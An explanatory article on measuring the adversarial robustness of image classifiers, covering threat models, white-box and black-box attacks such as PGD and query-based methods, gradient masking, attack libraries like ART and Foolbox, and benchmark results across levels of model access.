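# Tools for testing the robustness of deep learning models with white-box and black-box access

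## Adversarial robustness and the kinds of access a tester can have

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Deep neural networks are often not robust. Changing a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier name the wrong object. Researchers have studied this effect in neural networks, and tried to fix it, since about 2013. To measure robustness, a tester acts as the attacker, using a program to search for a change to each test input that makes the model fail, and counts how often the search succeeds. Some of these programs need the model's weights, internal states and gradients (white-box access). Others need only its outputs, which may be scores, a label or text (black-box access).

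Random trials are a poor substitute for a deliberate search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches specifically for inputs that cause one.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Take a classifier that computes one score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, the changed input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

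$$\arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and $p$ sets the norm used to measure it. The ℓ0 norm counts how many input values differ. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. On images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, while an ℓ0 budget of 8 lets the attacker rewrite up to eight values completely.

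The distance from an input to a wrong answer is defined only once a norm is chosen, and the choice matters even for a model with two inputs. Let $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, and let the model answer "yes" when $f$ is above zero. At $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ the score is 0.4. An attacker who wants a "no" lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. Moving both by $t$ lowers the score by $3t$, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is $0.4/3 \approx 0.133$. The smallest ℓ2 change is $0.4/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.179$. The smallest ℓ1 change is 0.2, which comes from changing only $x_1$, the input with the larger weight. The smallest ℓ0 change is 1, since changing one input is enough.

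The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack, which is harder). Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They concede that ℓp norms are a poor match for real threats. For example, someone disguising malware can change any number of bytes as long as the program still does its damage. But they defend the norms as precise, and argue that a model which fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

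### Robust accuracy, and why an attack can only bound it from above

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, write the ideal version as

$$\operatorname{ra}_\varepsilon(f) = 1 - \mathbb{P}\{\exists\,\delta : \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon,\ \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) \neq y\}.$$

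The symbol $\exists$ ("there exists") means that an input counts as robust only if no harmful change exists anywhere within the budget, and an attack cannot establish that. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the input is not robust. If it finds none, one may still exist that the search missed because it was too short or went the wrong way, but the tester counts the input as robust in either case. The measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on the true robustness, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Lower bounds require proofs. For the two-input model the proof is one line, since an ℓ∞ change of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by at most $3\varepsilon$, so the answer cannot flip when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.133. For large neural networks, such proofs mostly take too much computation or apply only to networks designed with the proof in mind.

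Attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal, can have a different denominator from robust accuracy, so the two don't always add up to 100%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of neural networks that read marks on paper ballots, restates another team's robust accuracy of 70.69% as an attack success rate of 29.31%. That subtraction counts every input the model misclassified before the attack as a success. Many testers attack only inputs that the model already classifies correctly, as the ballot study does in its own experiments. Under that method, a model with 90% accuracy on clean inputs and 70.69% robust accuracy would have an attack success rate of about 21%.

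The acceptable attack success rate depends on the use. The ballot study considers a two-candidate race with a 2-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. In this scenario, every ballot carries a faint printed pattern that the scanner mistakes for a vote 10% of the time. If 30% of the voters whose ballots then show two votes submit them anyway, the candidate who should have lost wins by half a point. Robust accuracy here is 90%, which would be an excellent score on most leaderboards.

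A single budget also hides a good deal. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$. If $d^\star(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify $x$, then, in the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the ideal curve over a test set $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\big[d^\star(x) > \varepsilon\big],$$

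where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An attack supplies some distance $d(x) \geq d^\star(x)$, so the measured curve lies on or above the ideal one. Attacks that look for the smallest harmful change give the whole curve in one run per input. Attacks that work within a fixed budget have to run again for each value of $\varepsilon$.

Two models' robust accuracy curves can cross as the perturbation budget grows, so a ranking measured at one budget may not hold at another. Yadav and colleagues compared a large convolutional network, WideResNet-28-10, with the small and much older LeNet-5 on KMNIST, a set of images of handwritten Japanese characters. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 had 94.99% robust accuracy and LeNet-5 had 87.34%. At 20/255, WideResNet-28-10 fell to 30.65% and LeNet-5 to 57.57%.

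### The levels of access

From most to least, a tester can have the following.

| Access | What the tester gets for an input | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Everything, including internal states and the derivative of any loss | A developer's own model, or one with public weights |
| Full scores | A probability or score for every class | A classifier with few classes, or a model that runs encrypted on the user's own hardware |
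| Top-k scores | Scores for the k likeliest classes only | A commercial image-recognition service |
| Label or text only | The chosen label, or the text of the answer | A photo-tagging app, a chatbot |
| No queries | Nothing until the final attempt | A malware filter on someone else's network |

The literature on image classifiers usually counts all four lower rows as black-box access, but usage varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies log-probabilities, which are a form of score, as "grey-box" access, along with some internal activations. A reader comparing a "black-box" result for a language model with one for an image classifier should check whether the tester saw scores.

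The basic attack for the top row is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard white-box test. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. PGD repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

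The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether increasing each input value raises or lowers the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls the result back into the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes around the original input. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. On the two-input model with $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\varepsilon = 0.16$, PGD lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ at each step. The score falls from 0.4 to 0.28, 0.16, 0.04 and then −0.08, so the answer flips at the fourth step, at the point (0.14, 0.36).

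Without weights there is no gradient to take, and each family of black-box attacks puts something in its place.

A score-based attack queries the model at slightly changed inputs. It then either estimates the gradient from the differences in score or keeps the random changes that help the attack. A gradient estimate can be used directly in the PGD formula.

A decision-based attack starts from an input that already gets the wrong label, such as a picture of something else, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The attack takes small trial steps near the decision boundary to find which directions flip the label, and uses the results in place of the gradient.

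In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate model they have full access to, then tries the resulting adversarial example on the target. The attack works to the extent that the two models have similar decision boundaries.

Less access costs more queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient by adding random noise $u_i$ to the image and subtracting it again,

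$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y\,|\,x+\sigma u_i) - P(y\,|\,x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i ,$$

and ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. With full scores the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When they could see only the top class and its score, success was 93.6% and the median 49,624. With the label alone they had to invent a score, namely how often the label survives random noise, and the median rose to 2.7 million queries for 90% success. One commercial service at the time charged upwards of 2.40 dollars per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price the median attack would cost about 22 dollars with full scores and about 6,500 dollars with labels. The query budget, the number of calls an attack may make, is thus part of the threat model as much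 as $\varepsilon$ is. It also needs a unit, because a white-box "query" can mean a backward pass through the network (the computation of a gradient) as well as a forward one.

### Why white-box results should never look better

A white-box tester can also use every black-box attack, because a tester with more access can always ignore the extra information. For example, someone who holds the weights can run the model, read only the labels, and carry out any label-only attack as an outsider would.

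Let $B$ be the set of black-box attacks and $W$ the larger set open to the white-box tester, so that $B \subseteq W$. Write $c_a(x) = 1$ if the model still classifies $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The robust accuracy that a tester measures with a set $A$ of attacks, counting an input as lost if any attack in the set breaks it, is

$$\operatorname{RA}_A = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x}\ \min_{a\in A} c_a(x).$$

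Enlarging a set cannot raise its minimum, so $\operatorname{RA}_W \leq \operatorname{RA}_B$, meaning that with perfect search, white-box robust accuracy cannot exceed black-box robust accuracy. The formula for true robust accuracy has no term for access, because access affects only how hard adversarial examples are to find, not whether they exist.

If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the same model, with the same inputs, norm, budget and goal, the white-box search has failed. It missed adversarial examples that the black-box attack found, which the tester can confirm by running them through the model.

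Mądry and colleagues found, as expected, that white-box attacks reduced accuracy more than transfer attacks did. Their robust network for small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 set) kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 64% against transfer attacks. Their network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% and more than 95%, respectively.

The inequality concerns the best attack at each level, and published attacks can fall well short of that. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, compared targeted attacks that see the top label and its score with SignFlip, which sees only the label. With up to 100,000 queries, SignFlip mostly outperformed them. This is consistent with the argument above, because a tester who has the score could ignore it and run SignFlip. But the level of access alone is not enough to judge how strong a test is.

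### Gradient masking: a worked example

In the earlier example of $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ at (0.3, 0.2), a black-box tester who knows that the model is linear but doesn't know its weights can recover them with three score queries. The scores at (0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3) are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raised the score by 0.2, so the weight of $x_1$ is 2. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowered it by 0.1, so the weight of $x_2$ is −1. These weights give a constant term of zero, so the black-box tester now knows as much about the model as a white-box tester.

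Suppose the developer now adds a "defence" that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the model. The score becomes flat except for jumps where $x_1$ or $x_2$ passes 0.25, 0.35 and so on, and the gradient is zero on each flat stretch. PGD computes $\operatorname{sgn}(0) = 0$, adds nothing, and stays at (0.3, 0.2) however many steps the tester runs. A random starting point might happen to be misclassified, but PGD would not move from there either. When tested with PGD from the original input, the model appears robust at every budget.

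A query search does better. At a budget of 0.16, let it try the four corners of the allowed square. One corner is (0.14, 0.36), which rounds to (0.1, 0.4) and scores −0.2, so the answer flips. The three score queries also still work, because all three points lie on the rounding grid, and the weights they recover point straight at that corner. (Queries spaced 0.001 apart would have returned three identical scores. Score-based attacks have settings too, and bad ones blind them just as thoroughly.)

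Rounding increased the true distance only from 0.133 to 0.15. The input $x_1$ now has to fall below 0.15 before it rounds down to 0.1, and no smaller change flips the answer. Judging by the PGD result alone, the distance would appear to have become infinite.

Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also contains an early case of a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one. The researchers trained a digit classifier to resist small changes (0.15 per pixel) and attacked it with changes of 0.3. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 10.12% of the time when applied directly to the model. When applied to a surrogate trained using only the target's labels, it produced examples that fooled the target 38.54% of the time.

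A white-box tester who notices the masking can usually repair the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a repair for steps like rounding, whose output is close to their input. The tester runs the model forwards unchanged but computes the gradient as if the step were not there. In the example, this restores the gradient (2, −1), and four PGD steps of 0.04 again reach (0.14, 0.36). The paper found that seven of nine recent defences relied on masked gradients. It also lists symptoms of masking, including a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and a success rate that does not grow with the budget or stays below 100% when the budget is unlimited.

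Masking can occur in networks with no defence or deliberate rounding step. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes it in ordinary networks that were unusual only in their extreme confidence. For one image, the network's two raw scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The conversion to probabilities raises $e$ to each score and divides by the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic the smaller term vanishes, which leaves exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is proportional to the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here (1, 0) − (1, 0), so it is zero. One network (a ResNet-20) had a measured robust accuracy of 1.000 at a budget of 255/255, which is impossible because that budget lets the attacker replace the entire image. The same attack reduced the figure to 0 when it used a loss based on the raw scores. When the researchers trained the network on a wider range of marks, its measured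 robust accuracy under the first loss rose from 0.168 at 4/255 to 0.647 at 16/255, although true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

Yadav and colleagues provide the clearest recent case of the reversed order. They tested random feature classifiers with PGD and with SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the input. These classifiers pass the input through a large fixed bank of random functions, and only a linear layer on top is trained. The results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 were as follows.

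| Classifier and data | Clean accuracy | After PGD (white-box) | After SPSA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features, Fashion-MNIST | 89.66% | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Laplacian features, KMNIST | 89.43% | 84.62% | 30.12% |

The Gaussian row has the usual order. A tester who used only PGD on the Laplacian model would have concluded that the attack barely affects it, but SPSA shows that at most 30.12% of its answers survive. The SPSA figure, like the PGD one, is only an upper bound. From a budget of 20/255 onwards, the Gaussian model's figure keeps falling towards zero but the Laplacian model's levels off near 8%, probably because SPSA also gets stuck on some inputs.

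### The tester's access and the attacker's

So far the tester and the attacker have been the same person. In practice, a tester may have more or less access to the model than the expected attacker will.

Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of the largest AI models are often restricted to black-box queries and have days rather than weeks to work. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels: black-box with minimal information about the model (AL1), grey-box with substantial information (AL2), and white-box with comprehensive information (AL3). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the levels of model access as cumulative, so that white-box includes grey-box and grey-box includes black-box. The ordering argument relies on the same nesting. These evaluations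 mostly test for dangerous capabilities rather than whether small changes fool the model, but the same reasoning applies. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak, and a tester with less access has fewer ways to strengthen it.

A tester who has less access than the attacker will overestimate the model's robustness. If an outside team tests a model through an interface and the weights are later published or stolen, attackers can run PGD, which the testers could not. Carlini and colleagues point out that a sound white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but a black-box evaluation implies nothing about robustness to white-box ones. They also apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and say testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works even when the attacker cannot see the weights.

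When the tester has more access than the attacker, the figure understates the model's robustness to that attacker, sometimes by a lot. A developer who tests with full gradients may find that the model classifies almost no inputs correctly under attack, while real attackers see only labels and have to pay for each one. If those attackers need about as many queries as the label-only attack above, which used 2.7 million, and the provider cuts off accounts after a few thousand, the practical danger from direct queries may be small even though the low white-box figure is correct. This reasoning applies less to transfer attacks, because an attacker with a good surrogate needs no queries.

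## Attack libraries: ART, Foolbox and what their interfaces ask of a model

Researchers usually publish a new attack as code for their own models in one deep learning framework, so a tester running ten attacks would have to adapt ten programs. An attack library removes most of that work because its developers define a standard wrapper for models and write each attack to interact only with that wrapper. The attacks a tester can run then depend on what the wrapper can return.

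The main example here is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. ART covers attacks on a model's inputs, which its developers call evasion attacks, as well as attacks that corrupt training data, copy a model or expose private training data. Only evasion attacks matter for robustness as defined above.

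### How ART wraps a model

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a common interface for all attacks. The tester creates an attack with a wrapped model, then calls the attack's `generate` method on an array of inputs, which returns the changed inputs in an array of the same shape.

The most basic wrapper has a `predict` method, which returns one number per class for each input and is enough for black-box attacks. Wrappers for PyTorch and TensorFlow models add `loss_gradient`, the derivative of the loss, which PGD needs at every step, and `class_gradient`, the derivative of each class's score. According to the documentation of Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators* module, any wrapper with `loss_gradient` works with white-box attacks.

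In Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module, each attack's constructor specifies the kind of model wrapper it accepts. PGD, the fast gradient method and Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) all require loss gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the model predict a wrong class, also require class gradients. The decision-based Boundary and GeoDA attacks accept any classifier. Nicolae and colleagues list seventeen attacks and describe three of them (Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO) as black-box.

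ART's types distinguish gradients from predictions, but not scores from labels. They don't show whether `predict` returns probabilities or a one-hot label (1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest). The ZOO attack estimates gradients from changes in the probabilities. One-hot output doesn't change until the label does, so ZOO would almost always estimate a gradient of zero and fail. A tester who overlooked this would wrongly record the model as robust.

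The wrapper also affects gradient masking. Nicolae and colleagues explain that if the tester declares a preprocessing defence to the wrapper, ART backpropagates through it, or approximates the gradients where the defence has no useful derivative. For the rounding defence in the earlier example, this approximation is the fix Athalye and colleagues described. But if the developer had put the rounding inside the network, ART could not detect it, and PGD would get zero gradients again. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the rounding was given to the constructor as a preprocessing defence or as part of the model.

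### One model tested twice

Take a PyTorch network, `net`, that sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A tester who has the weights can write:

```python
model = PyTorchClassifier(net, loss=CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10, clip_values=(0, 1))
attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(model, norm=np.inf,
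    eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255, max_iter=100)
x_adv = attack.generate(x, y)
```

Now suppose the same network sits behind a web service. The tester writes a function, `ask_service`, that sends images to the service and returns the labels in one-hot form:

```python
model = BlackBoxClassifier(ask_service,
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10, clip_values=(0, 1))
attack = BoundaryAttack(model, targeted=False)
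x_adv = attack.generate(x)
```

The first statement no longer includes the network or its loss, which rules out every attack that needs a gradient from the model under test. (According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, `BlackBoxClassifier` also accepts a table of inputs with known labels in place of a function, but this is little use for a search, which needs labels or scores for inputs that aren't in the table.) The tester can still use Boundary, GeoDA and HopSkipJump, plus ZOO if the service returns scores. The tester can also try a transfer attack by wrapping a surrogate model in `PyTorchClassifier`, running PGD on it, and sending the results to the service.

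Switching from PGD to the Boundary attack changes the amount of computation far more than the code. PGD with 100 iterations needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes per image. The Boundary attack runs 5,000 iterations by default, each with at least one trial of 20 samples, so a full run takes at least 100,000 predictions per image. An iteration can use up to 25 trials, so the total could reach the millions. At the price mentioned earlier, 100,000 predictions cost about 240 dollars per image.

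ART supports testers who have a model's weights but want to simulate an attacker who doesn't. Its `QueryEfficientGradientEstimationClassifier` replaces the true gradient with a sampled estimate like the one Ilyas and colleagues used, and PGD then runs unchanged. With 50 samples per estimate, 100 PGD steps require at least 5,000 predictions per image.

The two runs above also measure different things. PGD looked for a change within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while the Boundary attack takes no budget and keeps shrinking the ℓ2 distance to the original. An ℓ2 distance of 0.5 could be a faint change to every pixel or a change of 0.5 to one value, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. To compare the two runs, the tester has to measure the ℓ∞ size of the change in each Boundary result and discard those over 8/255. A low success rate may then mean only that the attack was minimising the wrong norm. GeoDA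 would be a fairer comparison because it has a setting for the norm.

### Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvBox and Counterfit

Foolbox, from Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, has a lighter wrapper. The tester supplies the model and the range of valid inputs. Gradient attacks differentiate through the model, while decision-based attacks only query it. One call can take a list of perturbation budgets and return the result for each, which gives several points on a robustness curve.

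CleverHans, one of the oldest of these libraries, has no model wrapper in its current version. Each attack is a function that takes the model, also a function, as an argument. Most of the attacks require a differentiable model, but the PyTorch part includes HopSkipJump and SPSA, which do not.

Baidu's AdvBox supports several frameworks, including the company's own PaddlePaddle, and its developers focus more on black-box attacks against commercial cloud services. AdverTorch, a PyTorch library, began with white-box attacks. RBC Borealis later added black-box estimators so that the library could test models built in any framework.

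Microsoft's Counterfit is a command-line tool for running attacks from ART and from TextAttack, a library that attacks language classifiers by changing words and characters. The tester first writes a short "target" class, mainly to send inputs to the model and return its outputs. Because this class only has to return outputs, Counterfit suits security teams testing a deployed service, but it leaves out the gradient attacks that make up most of ART.

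| Tool | Access required | Input types | Maintenance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Gradients for most attacks; scores or labels for some | Images, tables, audio, video | Maintained, slowly |
| Foolbox | A differentiable model for most attacks; labels for some | Mainly images | Last numbered release in 2024 |
| CleverHans | A differentiable model for most attacks | Mainly images | Last numbered release in 2021 |
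| AdvBox | Gradients or predictions | Mainly images | Appears inactive |
| Counterfit | Predictions | Images, text, tables | Appears inactive; Microsoft has since built PyRIT for generative models |

ART is in the best condition of the five, but it isn't developing quickly. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025, and OpenTrain found in June 2026 that the code had last changed on 12 December 2025. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version dropped support for the MXNet framework and TensorFlow 1, but the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation still lists MXNet.

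### What the interface leaves to the tester

A shared interface makes an attack easy to run, but the user still has to choose the attack, tune it and make its results comparable with other people's. ART's defaults show how easily users can make mistakes in doing so.

PGD in ART has a default perturbation budget ε of 0.3 and a default step size of 0.1. On pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and almost any image classifier will fail. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, 0.3 is less than a third of one brightness level, and almost any classifier will pass. A tester who lowers ε to 8/255 also needs to lower the step size, because the default is more than three times that budget.

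The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation allows a PyTorch model to return raw scores, probabilities "or anything else", but recommends raw scores so that attacks work efficiently. Other outputs can cause the vanishing gradients seen in the overconfident ballot classifiers.

When the tester doesn't supply true labels, ART's untargeted attacks use the model's own predictions. If the model already gets an image wrong, the attack pushes the image away from that wrong answer, possibly to the right one. A tester who then counts correct answers over the whole test set will include some images that the model got right only because of the attack. Attacking only the images that the model classifies correctly avoids this problem. The default goal also differs between attacks, which is easy to miss. ART's PGD is untargeted by default, while its Boundary attack is targeted.

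Attacks with the same name can differ between implementations. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD, FAB (which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction) and the score-based Square attack. By default, ART's `AutoAttack` class runs PGD, the two versions of Auto-PGD, DeepFool and Square. Because it uses DeepFool instead of FAB, the robust accuracy it gives isn't strictly comparable with a published AutoAttack figure. Likewise, Nicolae and colleagues note that their Carlini–Wagner attack uses a different optimiser from the original. The AttackBench benchmark measures how much such differences between implementations matter.

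### Auto-ART: checks before the attack

Talluri (2026) tries to automate some of these decisions with Auto-ART, a framework of more than 50 attacks. The framework first checks the model for masked gradients and estimates its robustness, then uses the results to adjust which attacks it runs.

Its test for masking combines three signals and flags a model when at least two of them exceed their thresholds:

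- the average size of the loss gradient, above 0.1 (Talluri calls this measure FOSC);
- the gap between white-box and black-box results, above 0.15;
- the sensitivity of the gradient to small random noise, above 0.1.

A separate score, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), involves no attack. It takes the network's internal representation of 500 images just before the final layer and compares the average distance between classes with the spread inside each class:

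$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. Well-separated classes give a score near 1.

Talluri tried the checks on ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with one fixed set of attacks. All ten classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and their robust accuracies at 8/255 range from 43.21% to 71.07%. Eight passed, with gradient sizes between 0.04 and 0.09. The two least robust models, at 60.27% and 43.21%, had gradient sizes of 0.11 and 0.14, and Talluri reports that they were flagged. The RDI ranked the models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings.

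It is doubtful that the two flagged models have masked gradients. Talluri gives neither the white-box/black-box gap nor the noise sensitivity for any of the ten models, and reports no stronger attack that lowers the flagged models' accuracy. A simpler explanation is that a test for large gradients will pick out the less robust models whether or not they mask their gradients, because a model's loss gradient tends to be large when small changes to the input easily change its answer.

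The more serious problem is that the gradient test misses common kinds of masking. The rounding defence has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't trigger the first signal. Adding noise of 0.01, as Talluri does, almost never moves an input from 0.3 past the jump at 0.25 or 0.35, so the gradient is still zero and the third signal isn't triggered either. Only the gap between PGD and the query search reveals the defence, and one signal out of three is not enough for a flag. The overconfident ballot classifiers would probably go unflagged for the same reason. As defined in the paper, the rule is better suited to models whose gradients are large and erratic, which can also mislead PGD.

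The gap test is sounder, but Talluri does not specify its direction, which determines whether a gap signals a problem. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, white-box attacks were at least 18 points ahead of transfer attacks. That gap exceeds 0.15 but is expected when white-box attacks work properly. On the Laplacian classifier that Yadav and colleagues tested, the black-box attack was more than 50 points ahead, which a threshold of 0.15 easily catches. But a black-box lead need not reach 15 points to reveal a problem, since a single image that only the black-box attack breaks within the same budget shows that PGD missed an adversarial example.

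Averages can hide this entirely. Suppose PGD breaks the first 50 of 100 images and a black-box attack breaks the other 50. Robust accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the gap is zero, but no image withstands both. Comparing the results image by image reveals this without running more attacks. No comparison helps if both attacks fail on the same images, as PGD and a badly spaced query search both did on the rounding defence.

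Talluri also reports that the full set of checks detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients (92%). Without the gap test, the checks detected 10 (83%). But Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach 92% on those same 12 configurations, and gives no false alarm rate. The thresholds come only from CIFAR-10 models, and Talluri accepts that other data may need different ones.

The RDI has a narrower use because it never changes an input, so it can't show whether a small change would cross a class boundary. An ordinary undefended network can separate clean images very well and still have almost no robust accuracy. All ten of Talluri's models had substantial robustness, so the correlation of 0.82 doesn't cover that case. The speed advantage is also unclear. Talluri reports a speedup of about thirtyfold, based on 12 seconds against 360 for AutoAttack, but a runtime table in the same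 paper lists 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack on the largest model.

In Auto-ART's other main result, robust accuracy across the ten models was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. Models trained against ℓ∞ changes were weakest against ℓ1 changes. The result supports testing more than one norm, although the size of the drop depends on the budget chosen for each. But the attacks listed for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 tests all use gradients, so a model with gradient masking that the check misses could look robust in these tests too.

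A tester who can only see the model's predictions can use very little of this screening. The gradient and noise signals require `loss_gradient`, the RDI requires the network's internal representation, and the gap test requires a white-box result to compare with the black-box one.

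## One model tested at four levels of access: the Tsinghua benchmark and CANARY

Attack libraries supply white-box and black-box attacks but leave testers to compare them. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), most of them at Tsinghua University, made that comparison in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked 16 image classifiers with full access, through a surrogate model, with scores only and with labels only. Each existing library had fewer than 10 of the 15 attacks they wanted, so they wrote their own platform. They called it RealSafe in the paper's 2020 conference version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, and later renamed it ARES.

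### Fifteen attacks and two curves

The benchmark has five white-box attacks, four transfer attacks, four score-based attacks and two decision-based attacks. These 15 attacks use 12 distinct methods, because three gradient methods are run both on the target and on a surrogate. Eight of the models classify CIFAR-10 photographs and eight classify ImageNet photographs, and each group includes one undefended network for comparison. Dong and colleagues included defences that other researchers had already broken, to see how robust they would appear at each level of access. Where a defence masked its gradients, the white-box attacks used an approximate gradient, or an average one if the gradient was random.

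The Tsinghua benchmark plots two curves for each model and attack. One is the robustness curve defined earlier. The other holds the perturbation budget fixed and plots accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of iterations or queries. If two defences both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100, only the strength curve shows the difference. Iterations and queries are different units. NES, the sampled-gradient attack of Ilyas and colleagues, needed 200 queries per step with the benchmark's settings, so its limit of 20,000 queries allowed only 100 steps.

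### The ranking depends on access

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that five of the models still classified correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, is nearly the same as PGD. NATTACK is a score-based attack that learns a probability distribution around the image whose samples are likely to fool the model, rather than estimating a gradient.

| Model | No attack | White-box BIM | Transfer BIM | Score-based NES | Score-based NATTACK |
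|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 87.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| RSE | 86.1 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| ADP | 94.1 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

PGD-AT is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method, which trains the network on adversarial examples made with PGD. TRADES is a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. RSE (random self-ensemble) adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. ADP combines three networks trained to make diverse predictions.

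Under white-box BIM, TRADES is the most robust of the five and RSE is far behind. Under NES, RSE comes first by 13 points. Under the transfer attack, the undefended network does as well as PGD-AT, although it gets every image wrong when the attacker has its gradients. The two decision-based attacks, which RSE also resisted, have no column because they minimise ℓ2 distance.

The ranking of defenses also depends on the budget. TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT under white-box attack at a budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues therefore advised researchers to publish the full curve of accuracy against budget instead of accuracy at a single budget.

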